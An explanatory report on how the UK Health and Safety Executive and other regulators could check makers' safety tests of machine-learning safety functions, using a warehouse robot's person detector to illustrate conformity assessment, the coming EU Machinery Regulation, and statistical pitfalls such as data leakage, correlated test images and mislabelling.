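# Can regulators check industry's safety tests of AI systems? The UK Health and Safety Executive and its counterparts

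## What does it mean for a regulator to check a safety test?

Companies that make machines for workplaces mostly test the safety of those machines themselves, and a public regulator then has to decide how far to trust the results. In Great Britain that regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to make it safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, and to carry out whatever testing that takes. On 23 May 2018 Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour life peer, asked the government in a written question (HL8200) whether section 6 covers machine-learning software that controls physical things in a workplace, designs articles for use there, or supports human decisions that affect people's health and safety. He also asked whether testing regimes existed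 for each of these uses.

Baroness Buscombe replied for the Department for Work and Pensions on 5 June 2018, and Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, has the full text. She wrote that section 6 applies to artificial intelligence and machine-learning software but lays down no particular testing regime. The designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier has to develop tests that are sufficient to demonstrate that the product is safe, and HSE would continue to monitor the technology. She gave one answer for all three uses. Most of the difficulty lies in two questions she did not address: who decides whether a supplier's tests are sufficient, and what that person would need to decide.

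Carnegie UK (2022), a foundation that had worked with Lord Stevenson on the question, complained to a House of Commons committee that the 2018 answer had "languished in obscurity". It suggested asking companies with robots in their warehouses what tests the software had undergone and whether any of it had failed. A later parliamentary question asked the Department for Work and Pensions what testing it had relied on for AI software supplied for its own use. The department's reply, also on Parallel Parliament, did not name any test. It said that the department was exploring AI and would work with HSE where appropriate. This is weak evidence about what the department did, but it suggests that nobody had an answer ready. HSE guidance also narrows the 2018 answer somewhat, because section 6 applies only where more specific product safety law does not.

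### HSE, goal-setting law and learned machines

HSE protects workers, and members of the public put at risk by work activities. Its inspectors visit workplaces, follow up reports of accidents and, where they find a breach, can write to the business, order improvements or stop a dangerous activity. HSE can also prosecute (in Scotland it recommends prosecution), and it reports over 300 convictions from its cases in 2024/25. It shares the work with local authorities, which generally cover warehouses, shops and offices, so a council inspector, rather than one from HSE, may visit the robots that worried Carnegie UK. As a market surveillance authority, HSE also checks machinery and equipment already on sale for use at work.

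Most of the law that HSE enforces is goal-setting, which means it sets the safety result a business must achieve and leaves the method to the business. HSE therefore says the law applies to any technology, including AI, and its planned work for 2026/27 includes new guidance on how the law applies to AI. This approach helps innovators, because no rules need rewriting before a new product can go on sale, but it makes the product harder to check. An inspector has to judge whether the maker chose a good test as well as whether the maker performed it, whereas a test prescribed by regulation would need only the second check.

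That judgment is harder for software that learns. A light curtain is a row of beams in front of an industrial press that cuts the power when something breaks a beam. An engineer wrote that rule down, so an inspector can read it, push a rod through the beams and watch the press stop. If the beams are replaced with a camera that uses machine learning to recognise people, developers do not write rules for what a person looks like. They collect example images, label which ones contain a person, and let an algorithm adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs match the labels. Lord Rees of Ludlow told the House of Lords, in the *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), that machines gain expertise this way "without being programmed in detail". The drawback is that the system's behaviour depends on the examples instead of written rules. HSE's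 Foresight Centre said in SHP's *How AI could benefit the world of work and impact on OSH* (2016) that a machine that trains on awful data will make awful responses.

A learned safety function is a protective function that depends on machine learning, such as stopping a robot when a person is near. Its test result is a success rate on a particular set of examples. How well that rate predicts performance in a different warehouse, with different lighting and clothing, depends on how the maker chose the examples, which nobody can tell from the rate alone.

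### Three depths of checking

A regulator can check a maker's safety test by reading the report, auditing how the maker ran the test, or running the test again. The MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test that garages perform on British cars more than three years old, provides an everyday example of each.

A regulator can check a safety test by reading the report, much as someone buying a used car looks at its MOT certificate. Reading takes little effort and can catch a missing page, a score below the required threshold, or a test on a different model from the one for sale. But the reader has to trust that the document is honest and complete. *How we're tackling MOT fraud*, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which oversees the tests, describes "ghost MOTs", where a tester issues a pass certificate for a vehicle he has never seen. Such a certificate may look like any other. The agency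 counted 32 successful prosecutions for MOT malpractice in 2024/25, up from 20 in 2021/22, and it stops testing at around 300 garages a year. Even a truthful report can mislead a reader, because its writer chose which trials to describe.

An examiner who visits the garage is auditing. She watches a tester at work, looks for the calibration record of the brake-testing machine, and compares the log of passes with the day's bookings. She doesn't have to test a car herself. She would probably catch a ghost MOT, where a car is passed without being tested, but would probably miss a tester who takes care only while she is in the room. An auditor of a learned system would ask who selected the test images, who labelled them, whether anyone threw out awkward results, and whether the version that passed is the version on sale. Kim (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observes that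 few resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces. An auditor needs both, because a company can follow a sound procedure for a test that measures the wrong thing.

A regulator can check a test by running it again, as the DVSA does in its annual compliance survey, where its experts retest a random selection of vehicles. According to What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars*, the 2023/24 survey found that 10.7% of cars that had passed should have failed. The headline figure is too high, because the magazine applied that rate to all 26.7 million cars due a test, including those that fail. An earlier survey, reported in AM Online's *One in 10 cars passed by MOT garages should have failed* (2023), involved 1,732 retests and led to 27 disciplinary actions and 164 warning letters. Examiners disagreed with garages most often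 over tyres, then brakes, then suspension. Fewer than two thousand retests were therefore enough to estimate an error rate across millions of tests, which the DVSA could not have done by reading certificates.

Even a regulator that repeats a test has to take some things on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It ranks them by how much the auditor has to assume. At the lowest level, an outside team spends a few weeks testing one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. It can find glaring problems, but not a gap between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do. At the next level, auditors work for months, mainly from direct evidence, and may reproduce the company's own evaluations,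 which lets them detect cherry-picked results. They still assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The upper two levels are meant to detect deliberate concealment, and require continuous monitoring and access to nearly everything the company does. According to the paper, neither is feasible yet. The proposal is untried, and several of its many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, but ranking checks by how much the checker has to assume also works well for machinery.

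### Who checks, and when

How deeply someone checks is separate from who does the checking. Conformity assessment is the general term for the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets its legal requirements, and it takes different forms.

Under self-certification, the maker tests its own product and declares that it meets the law, with no outside approval. For some products, the law requires assessment by an outside body, usually a private organisation that the state has designated, which is called an approved body in Great Britain and a notified body in the European Union. Under the strictest arrangement, the regulator itself must agree. In Great Britain, certain high-hazard activities need HSE's consent, and businesses in these industries often support their applications with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for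 a stated use.

The argument for leaving the task to makers is that no outsider will know a product as well as the engineers who built it. HSE says the central principle of health and safety law is that those who create a risk are best placed to manage it. But makers have a conflict of interest, which leads Kim to favour third-party assurance. Brundage and colleagues write that the approach of companies "grading their own homework" has a chequered record in many industries. They also concede that outsiders without this conflict may lack the access they need to assess the risk. An approved body that only reads the maker's file may therefore learn less than a regulator that buys a self-certified machine and tests it.

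Two other arrangements fall outside this scheme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no regulatory powers that tests advanced AI models. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety issues that developers fixed before release. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator and developers examine a new product before the normal rules apply or change. HSE has run one for safety technology in construction.

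A regulator's task also depends on when it checks. Before a product is sold, a checker has to predict how it will behave in workplaces nobody has seen yet. After an accident, an investigator starts from one known failure and asks what caused it and whether anyone broke the law. British employers must report deaths, specified injuries and certain near misses under 2013 regulations. A ministerial answer of April 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2026), confirms that this duty applies however the employer came to identify the incident. HSE assesses every report and selects which to investigate based on the risk to people and what the regulator might achieve.

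An investigation has a definite event to examine, but somebody may already be hurt. An investigator who arrives weeks after an injury may also find a different version of the software running. Carnegie UK asked how companies assess risk when they release new robot software rapidly, and noted that an Amazon representative had twice told MPs about improving processes "on the fly". Checks before sale can also become outdated, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

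### Technical capacity

The DVSA can run its retests because its examiners know the standard, have the car in front of them, own the right equipment, get paid to spend the time, and work for an agency that can discipline the garage. Those are the five components of technical capacity, the yardstick for judging HSE and its counterparts throughout:

- Skills. The regulator needs people who understand the hazard and people who understand how developers train and test learned software. A robotics engineer may not notice a badly chosen set of test images, and a data scientist may not know how workers reach into a machine to clear a jam.
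- Access to systems and data. This means the version actually on sale, the test and training data, the records of failed runs and the staff who conducted them.
- Testing tools, such as rigs, computers and test data that the maker has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare for them.
- Time and money. With what they describe as very high uncertainty, the same group puts the lightest audit of a frontier AI company at about $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level at $1 million or more. A check on one machine's camera should cost far less, but a regulator has many machines to think about.
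- Legal powers, both to obtain evidence and to act on it. An HSE inspector can enter premises, require documents and have a suspect article tested.

Strength in one component does not make up very well for weakness in another. Suppose a warehouse robot relies on a camera to stop when a person steps into its path, and the maker reports that the system spotted the person in 9,980 of 10,000 test images. The regulator has capable staff, suitable computers, a budget and the power to demand records. It obtains the robot and the test images, runs the test again and gets the same result. But the maker bought the vision software from another firm, which has deleted the images it used to train the system. The regulator therefore cannot discover that the test images came from the same video recordings as the training images, often a fraction of a second apart. The score mostly shows that the system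 can recognise people in images almost identical to those it was trained on, and only a comparison of the two sets would reveal this.

The regulator could film its own volunteers in a dim aisle and try the robot on them. This would be worth doing and might well expose a dangerous product. But it would be a new test, with the regulator doing the maker's job at public expense, and the regulator still could not say whether the maker's 99.8% figure had ever been justified.

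## Who tests a learning machine before it enters a British workplace?

The maker of the warehouse robot whose camera spotted a person in 9,980 of 10,000 test images would ordinarily design the safety test, run it, judge the result and sign a declaration that the robot meets the law. The employer who buys the robot checks that the paperwork exists and that the robot suits the building. HSE has the power to examine the evidence behind the declaration, but nobody has to send HSE anything, so it will probably see none of that evidence before the robot starts work.

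### The maker's duties

HSE names three laws that machinery makers and suppliers need to know: the 1974 Act, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, and the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 (PUWER). In its 2018 answer to Lord Stevenson, the government mentioned only the 1974 Act. For a new machine, most of the detail is in the 2008 Regulations, which forbid a "responsible person" to place machinery on the market or put it into service unless it is safe. That person is the manufacturer or a representative the manufacturer has appointed in writing.

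The maker has to meet the essential health and safety requirements, a long list of results that the machine must achieve, derived from a 2006 European directive. One requirement is that a fault in the control system's hardware or software must not lead to a hazardous situation. The list contains no accuracy figure for a system that recognises people, so the maker decides whether 99.8% accuracy is good enough.

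The maker keeps the evidence in a technical file, with the drawings, the risk assessment, the standards followed and the test reports, and produces it if an enforcement authority asks. The file can leave out details of bought-in parts unless they are essential for checking that the machine complies. A regulator could fairly argue that the training history of a bought-in vision system is essential, but that doesn't help much if the robot's maker never had it.

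Finally, the maker draws up a declaration of conformity and fixes either the British UKCA mark or the European CE mark to the robot. Great Britain now accepts the CE mark indefinitely, according to the UK Government's statutory guidance, *Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008* (2025). On most machinery, either mark records the maker's own claim of conformity, though a buyer could easily take it for an official approval.

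HSE says section 6 of the 1974 Act still covers dealers and other intermediate suppliers, second-hand sales and equipment for hire, so it would cover a firm that rents out robots. Besides the duties on safety and testing in the 2018 answer, that firm must give its customers adequate information.

The duties under section 6 also last longer than those in the supply rules. Upfold (2020), in *LEV Systems & SMR08, etc*, a set of slides from an HSE machinery specialist, describes the duties in the 2008 Regulations as "one time" and contrasts them with a retrospective duty under section 6 to provide information. If a supplier learns in March that the camera misses people who are crouching, it has to warn the customers who took delivery in January. That is useful for software, whose faults often emerge in use, but it doesn't give HSE a new test to check.

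### When an outsider has to look

The more hazardous machinery listed in the 2008 Regulations follows a different route. The list includes various saws and presses, and protective devices designed to detect people. Makers can still certify a listed product themselves if they follow published standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must use an approved body, which either examines a sample of the product or approves the maker's quality system. According to a House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee report, summarised in Wired-GOV's *EU proposals could hit £9bn UK machinery exports* (2021), firms that built high-risk goods could often do the safety checks themselves.

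The rules for the robot's person-detecting camera depend on who develops and sells it, although a worker in the robot's path faces the same danger either way. If a camera company sells it separately as a safety component, it is on the list and will probably need an outside assessor unless a standard fully covers it. If the robot's maker develops the same camera and builds it in, the finished product is a driverless truck, which is not on the list, so the maker can certify it alone.

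When an approved body is involved, UK Government guidance requires it to be independent of the manufacturer and to examine the technical documentation and supporting evidence. The body can require corrections, or suspend or withdraw its certificate. It deals with the manufacturer, and HSE does not normally take part.

Standards are central to this arrangement because they determine which test counts. A standard for a laser scanner can specify an object of a certain size and require a driverless truck to stop for it. Specifying in a few lines what a camera system trained on examples must recognise is much harder. Electronic Specifier's *Taking on the challenge of mobile robot safety* describes the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, as a crucial advance, but adds that makers and operators have to work through a range of other standards.

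HSE commissioned *Review of key machinery safety standards and guidance* (RR1214) to identify gaps in existing documents. It covers autonomous mobile robots, autonomous agricultural vehicles and the possible use of AI for machinery safety. HSE states that the findings are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect its policy. HSE now describes the review as a way to identify opportunities for the safe adoption of new technology, which is a somewhat different emphasis from finding gaps.

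The independent study *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery* argues that control shifts from the operator to the machine at higher levels of automation. Existing standards do not cover the safety requirements that follow, so manufacturers find it difficult to build in a level of safety they can justify. A warehouse robot is smaller and slower than an autonomous quarry truck, but it too has no driver to brake when the software makes a mistake.

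### The employer's duties

Once the robot arrives, PUWER requires the employer to provide work equipment that is safe, suitable and maintained. Upfold calls Regulation 10 a "purchaser duty", meaning that the buyer must check that the machine met the product laws that applied to it. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Minimising machine safety risk* advises a thorough risk assessment and inspection to identify any problems with new machinery straight away.

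An employer can do some of this testing better than the maker, because it knows which aisles are dim, which shift wears dark overalls and where people kneel to pick from the bottom shelf. But it can rarely check the maker's score. Suppose a manager walks in front of the robot 50 times before accepting it, and each walk is like one of the maker's test images. With a miss rate of 0.2%, the robot has about a 90% chance of stopping every time. The manager will catch a very bad system this way but learn almost nothing about a mediocre one, even though a busy robot may meet people thousands of times a month.

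Software updates make this harder. According to the government guidance, a change that substantially alters a product's original performance, purpose or type makes it a new product, which must meet the law afresh. It isn't obvious whether retraining a camera's AI model counts as such a change. If it doesn't, no one repeats the conformity assessment, and the employer's continuing duties become the main safeguard. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation by an HSE scientist, discusses how to adapt traditional risk assessment to AI-driven autonomous systems, so HSE staff are at least working on what employers should do.

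### What users know about their own systems

HSE has some evidence about how well businesses understand the AI they use. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use from 14 sectors. They asked HSE staff to record uses they knew of, and gathered 150 of the examples through an anonymous online survey, run mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. They excluded another 47 entries, including duplicates, wish lists and complaints about AI. They then used a language model to sort the free-text descriptions into categories, and it chose the correct category for 84% to 87% of a sample of 100.

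The largest clear group, at 25.9%, was health and safety management, mostly people using generative AI to write documents such as risk assessments. Control of plant and equipment came next at 21.0%, including mobile robots and forklifts in automated warehouses. This group also includes a system that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry when a worker is in the danger zone, which looks very much like a learned safety function. Another 82 examples fitted no category.

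Early respondents answered so many questions with "don't know" or "not sure" that the researchers added these as formal choices. Among the computer vision examples, 23.5% of answers about the type of technology were "don't know", though that was only a handful of answers, since computer vision made up about 25 of the 247 examples. The researchers suggest that people often buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network. If so, an employer may not know that it has a learned system to assess.

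Some respondents said a third party had reviewed their systems, particularly for safety-critical uses. The third party was sometimes an outside company and sometimes another part of the same company, so an inspector who reads "independently validated" in a risk assessment will have to ask who did the validation.

The study can't establish how common any of this is. Respondents chose to take part and described their own systems, and the study states that its sample does not represent the sectors HSE regulates. The team had no time to pilot the seven questions. One asked how respondents made sure their systems were reliable and unbiased, but none asked for test results or who had tested the product before sale. The examples therefore show where learned systems are appearing, but give little evidence of whether anyone tested them properly. HSE staff continue to add to the database, which helps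 inspectors check whether a colleague has met a similar system before, but it is not a register of products on the market.

### What HSE can demand

HSE must make adequate arrangements to enforce the 2008 Regulations on machinery for use at work. It can ask for the robot's declaration and technical file at any time after sale, even if there has been no accident. The enforcement powers come from the 1974 Act, so inspectors have their usual powers over the robot, including taking it away and having it dismantled. HSE can prohibit the robot's use or prosecute the maker or importer, and Pinsent Masons' *Product regulations protecting workers* notes that courts can impose unlimited fines. The 2008 Regulations also allow a due diligence defence, which a maker would probably try to use if it had tested its camera the way its competitors did.

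Three practical problems limit HSE more than any lack of legal powers. It does not approve machinery before sale, so it has to pick out the robot from everything else on the market. Its inspectors have no authority over a factory abroad and will often have to work through an importer who knows little about the software. The 2008 Regulations make HSE responsible for the supply of workplace machinery, so HSE, rather than the council whose inspector sees the robot brake late, can demand the maker's file. HSE may not learn of the problem unless the council inspector reports it.

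### The European change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, bars makers from certifying some learned safety functions on their own. Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation* explains that the regulation's new list of high-risk machinery has two parts. Products in Part A always need outside assessment, while those in Part B need it only if the maker has not fully applied harmonised standards. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. The rules will therefore no longer treat a separate camera differently from a built-in one.

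The reform grew out of a European Commission report on AI, the Internet of Things and robotics, which concluded that product-safety law had gaps. Another argument for putting learned systems in Part A is that if no adequate standard exists for a learned camera, its maker both chooses the test and judges the result. A maker that certifies a saw against a detailed standard uses a test that other people chose.

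The Regulation also requires better evidence, much closer to what an auditor of the 99.8% score would want. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety-related operations, its technical documentation must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data, and how the maker developed, tested and validated it. An authority can request the safety software's source code or logic if it needs either to check compliance.

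The rule's reach is less certain. The robot's camera learned during development, and the maker may then freeze the model so that every unit behaves the same way until the next update. The maker could argue that a frozen model no longer evolves and so falls outside Part A. That reading would exclude many of the systems that prompted the concern, but the phrase "self-evolving" gives it some support. *Machinery safety regulation changing again*, from the manufacturers' trade body Make UK, lists AI-based safety functions and self-learning systems separately, which suggests that industry sees a difference.

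A maker can also design a robot so that it does not need an outside assessor. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot and the machine-learning camera only helps it plan a route, the camera is not ensuring a safety function. This would be a good result because an engineer can check the scanner with ordinary methods. Some respondents to HSE's study already keep a parallel safety system that does not use AI.

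### Northern Ireland and Great Britain

The EU Regulation will apply directly in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the UK's agreement with the EU on trade there. A statutory instrument, *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026), provides for its enforcement. The Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland, a separate body from HSE, will police machinery for use at work. The most serious offences carry up to two years in prison. British assessment bodies can certify products for the Northern Irish market if an extra mark appears beside the CE mark.

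The Commons approved the draft on 8 July 2026 by 317 votes to 103, according to Beyond the Vote's *Draft Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026). Jim Allister, the MP for North Antrim, had objected, arguing in *Submission from MR Jim Allister KC, Member of Parliament for North Antrim* (2026) that the instrument was politically and legally important and that its explanatory material was insufficient. Ministers made the instrument on 22 July, and it takes effect on 20 January 2027.

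The instrument is more limited in Great Britain, where it accepts machinery that meets the EU Regulation but leaves the older British route in place. A maker who uses the EU route must follow the EU's assessment procedure, including the outside assessor for anything in Part A, and keep the documentation available to HSE, in English, for at least ten years. From January a maker could therefore send the robot to an assessor and sell it throughout the EU and the UK, or do its own certification of the built-in camera under the 2008 Regulations and sell the robot in Great Britain with a UKCA mark. Most large makers will want the European market and will probably choose the assessor. The British route offers most to makers who sell only in Great Britain, or who doubt that the camera would pass.

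The government has said it will deal with this. It asked for evidence between July and October 2025 and received 48 responses, according to its *Government response to the call for evidence on machinery safety legislation*, updated on 25 February 2026. Of the respondents, 45 supported continued acceptance of CE marking and 43 wanted Great Britain to take a similar approach to the EU. The government promises to amend the 2008 Regulations with "similar measures" that are compatible with EU requirements. It does not say whether these will include compulsory outside assessment of learned safety functions, and respondents disagreed about compulsory assessment in general. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026) says only that the British changes will come "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

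### Should makers certify learned safety functions themselves?

Self-certification has several advantages. The 2008 Regulations cover machines from cranes to leaf blowers, and most of these have familiar hazards and settled tests. Requiring outside approval for all of them would cost a lot and prevent few injuries. Some respondents to the government worried that there would not be enough assessors even for a narrower scheme. Waiting for approval may also delay software updates that would make robots safer. A maker that signs its own declaration also can't blame an assessor for missing a fault.

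Industry seems content with the current rules. Oliver Selby, who chairs the British Automation and Robotics Association, told Automation Magazine that the framework is "sufficient and adequate" for robots that work alongside people, and that the gap is in customers' understanding and confidence. Controls, Drives & Automation's *New collaborative robot guidance* reports an industry estimate that 15–20% of customer enquiries about automation stall over uncertainty about safety. Both claims come from an industry that sells robots, but the concern is reasonable, because forklift trucks injure people too and delays in replacing them can prolong that risk.

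The case for self-certifying familiar machines doesn't carry over to learned ones. Self-certification works well where there is an agreed test and a poor product's faults show up fairly quickly. A learned camera may lack an agreed test, and a system that misses one person in 500 will look excellent in a demonstration. The buyer may not know that the machine contains a learned system, and HSE doesn't see the technical file unless it asks. An outside check before sale therefore seems worth its cost for learned functions that protect people, if not for the rest of the machine. The EU has drawn roughly that line, though "self-evolving" may be the wrong term to define it.

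HSE is writing guidance with Automate UK, a trade body, and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. The first stage covers robots that work alongside people, and the second will cover AI embedded in robotic systems. Such guidance should help careful makers choose better tests, but it won't give inspectors the results.

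## What would an inspector have to check in a test of a learned safety function?

Suppose HSE asks the maker of the warehouse robot, which self-certified the machine, for the evidence behind the robot's score of 9,980 out of 10,000 test images, a miss rate of 0.2%. An inspector has to retrace the maker's steps, from describing the robot's job to updating its software, because a mistake at any step can make the robot look safer than it is.

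### What must the detector do, and where?

"Detect people" is too vague to test. A usable description might be that the robot, travelling at up to 1.5 metres a second, must stop before it touches anyone standing, walking, kneeling or lying in its path, in any light the building has, even if a pallet hides half of them. Once the maker has written this down, an inspector can look for cases it leaves out, such as a worker carrying a box that covers their head and chest.

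Engineers usually write such a description before they write conventional software, but developers of learned systems may never write one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, lists the lack of a specification among the problems of verifying AI. A maker that collects images before describing the job will tend to describe whatever the images happen to show.

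The inspector also needs to know what counts as one test. The maker counted images, but a moving robot's camera captures the same person many times. Suppose the robot will stop in time if it detects someone in at least one of five consecutive frames, taken a tenth of a second apart. If misses were independent of each other, a 0.2% miss rate per frame would mean about three failures in 100 trillion approaches. But the five frames look almost identical, so a detector that misses a kneeling woman in one will probably miss her in all five. The true failure rate per approach could be anywhere between that figure and 0.2%, and the only way to find out is to test whole approaches.

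### Do the test images cover those conditions?

Suppose 9,950 of the images show people standing or walking, and 50 show people kneeling. The detector could miss 20 of the 50 kneeling people, detect everyone else, and still score 99.8%. People kneel in warehouses to pick from the bottom shelf, where they are low down, in poor light and often facing away from the robot. The inspector should therefore ask for the score in each condition and for the 20 missed images, which take a few minutes to look at and may well be the most informative part of the file.

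A system can also do well in tests but worse where it is used. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes trials of several ways for an orchard vehicle to detect pedestrians. A model that classified camera images by whether a person was in the vehicle's path seemed to work on test datasets, but did less well in the field. Another camera method, which traced the outline of each person, performed well. A laser-based method that looked for the reflective strips on high-visibility vests worked within four metres, but would fail if something covered the strips. The problems therefore depended on the method and the conditions, not simply on the use of cameras.

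Chambers, the HSE scientist, listed hazards of a small self-driving factory vehicle that uses cameras and lidar (laser ranging). They include glare that makes a shiny floor look like open space, and poor detection of dark colours after training on unbalanced data. He also scored four failure modes for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The highest total went to a vision system that misreads its surroundings because of novel lighting or unusual poses. The scores are illustrative, and his slides do not necessarily reflect HSE policy, but an inspector could take his list of hazards to a warehouse and check it against the maker's images in an afternoon.

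### How much do the numbers prove?

A tester who sees no misses in *n* independent trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. If the detector misses a proportion *p* of people, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*), which falls below 5% once *np* exceeds about 3. So 3,000 independent images without a miss would support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

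Test images are seldom independent, because makers usually film people and then cut the film into frames. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 recordings of 100 images each. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which measures how much the clustering shrinks the sample:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of images in each recording and ρ is the correlation between results within a recording. If ρ is 0, each image counts as independent evidence, and if ρ is 1, every image in a recording gives the same result. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. Dividing 3,000 by 50.5 gives an effective sample of about 59, and 3/59 is about 5%.

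A test with no misses can therefore support a claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000, or only of fewer than one in 20, depending on how the maker filmed the footage. The inspector can't work out from the results how correlated misses are, because a test without any doesn't show whether they come in groups. She has to ask how many recordings there were, how many people appeared in them and how many sites they were filmed at.

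Filming for longer would barely increase the effective sample. If each of the 30 recordings supplied 1,000 images instead of 100, the test would have 30,000 images, but the effective sample would rise only from 59 to 60. Making 30 more recordings would double the effective sample.

Breaking the results down by condition also leaves few images for each combination of conditions. Three levels of light, three kinds of clothing, four postures, three degrees of concealment and three distances make 324 combinations. If the maker spread 10,000 images evenly among them, each would get about 31, and finding no misses in one combination would show only that the miss rate there is below roughly 10%. Since nobody can test every combination thoroughly, a sensible maker records more images where a miss is likelier or would do more harm, and an inspector can ask why it chose those combinations.

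### Did the test images leak into training?

Near-identical frames in the training and test sets are an example of leakage, which means that information from the test reaches the model during development. This often happens by accident, as when a developer pools all the frames and has a program set aside a random fifth for testing. Every frame in the middle of a video has two neighbours, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. About 96% of the test frames will therefore have a near-identical frame in the training set.

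To avoid this, the maker should put each whole recording in either the training set or the test set, and preferably do the same with all the recordings of each person and each site. An inspector can ask for the list of recordings in each set. If she has both sets of images, a specialist can also run software that reduces each image to a short fingerprint and looks for matches between the sets.

Leakage can occur even if the developer never trains the model on the test images. If the developer repeatedly runs the test, studies the failures and adjusts the model, then after 30 rounds the score may depend a good deal on that particular set of images. An inspector could see this in the maker's log of test runs, if the maker kept one. Leakage can also come from a bought-in model, because the supplier may have trained it on public images that the robot's maker later used for testing.

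If nobody can produce the training data, the best remaining evidence is a set of recordings the maker filmed after freezing the model, at a site it hadn't used for training. Those recordings can't have leaked into the training data, and checking the dates is much easier than searching for duplicates.

### Who labelled the images, and who set the alarm threshold?

Somebody has to decide what each image shows before a test can mark the detector right or wrong. Suppose the labellers overlooked 50 people half hidden behind racking and marked those images as empty, and the detector missed 40 of the same people. The test would count those 40 misses as correct answers. The true result would be 60 misses in 10,050 images, three times the rate in the maker's report. Labellers and detectors tend to miss the same people, because a person whom a tired labeller can't see is often hard for the camera to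 pick up too. If the maker used another AI model to write the labels, the overlap could be greater.

An inspector can have someone else relabel a random sample, but the sample must be large. By the 3/*n* rule, if 300 images produce no disagreements, the label error rate is probably below 1%, but that limit is five times the miss rate the maker claims. Lowering it to 0.2% takes about 1,500 images with no disagreements. Chambers includes manual data entry errors among the causes of contaminated training data, which he rates as the hardest to detect of his four failure modes.

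An inspector should check the alarm threshold as carefully as the labels. A detector of this kind gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the robot stops if the score passes a threshold that the maker chose. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses 20 of the 10,000 people, and each robot stops needlessly once an hour. At 0.3 the detector misses only eight, but each robot stops six times an hour for shadows and loose plastic wrap. Warehouse managers dislike needless stops, so the maker has a commercial reason to set the threshold high.

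The 99.8% score doesn't measure any of this, because all 10,000 images contained a person. A detector that raised the alarm at every image would have scored 100%, so the inspector also needs the rate of false stops. She should also ask when the maker fixed the threshold. If it tried many thresholds on the test images and kept the one with the best result, it used those images for development. And if a customer's staff can change the threshold after delivery, the maker's test may no longer apply to the robot in use.

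The inspector also cannot treat the detector's scores as probabilities unless someone has checked them. A score of 0.99 may not mean that the detector is right 99 times in 100. Chambers lists overconfidence as a hazard and attributes it partly to makers who never validated the scores.

### What happens after retraining?

A year after the robot goes on sale, the maker retrains the camera's model and reports 10 misses in the same 10,000 images, down from 20. Six of those 10 may be people the old version spotted, because retraining adjusts the model's internal numbers all at once, and improving its detection of kneeling people can make it worse elsewhere. The inspector would want the maker to rerun the whole test and compare the two versions image by image. If the maker added the 20 missed images to the training data, it has to take them out of the test.

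The inspector also needs to know which version of the model is running in the warehouse. A specialist can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file on the robot and compare it with the one in the test record. This takes minutes if the maker recorded the fingerprint.

Some systems keep learning while they work. ISO/IEC warns that their behaviour moves progressively away from what the testers examined, which undermines the earlier evidence of safety. Even a model that no longer learns can perform worse if new lamps, darker uniforms or different racking take the robot outside the conditions the maker tested. Engineers call this drift, and Chambers recommends software to detect it and triggers that force retraining. He concedes that reassessments, whether at fixed intervals or after a trigger, can miss some risks that change over time.

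### What backs up the detector when it fails?

Chambers deals with this through layer of protection analysis, an established method in the process industries. He starts with an event that would lead to a collision, here a navigation error caused by drift, and assumes it happens once in ten years. Four layers could each prevent the collision. The vehicle's own anomaly detection, a remote operator and a hard-wired emergency stop button each fail one time in 10, and a separate lidar system fails one time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate of one in 100,000 years.

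The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, and Chambers warns that nobody can assume this for AI. If the anomaly detector learned from data similar to the main model's, it may fail in the same situations. An inspector who gives it no credit gets one collision in 100,000 years, which meets the target with no margin. The remote operator and the emergency button both depend on a human noticing the danger in time. If she also counts them as one layer, the result is one in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target.

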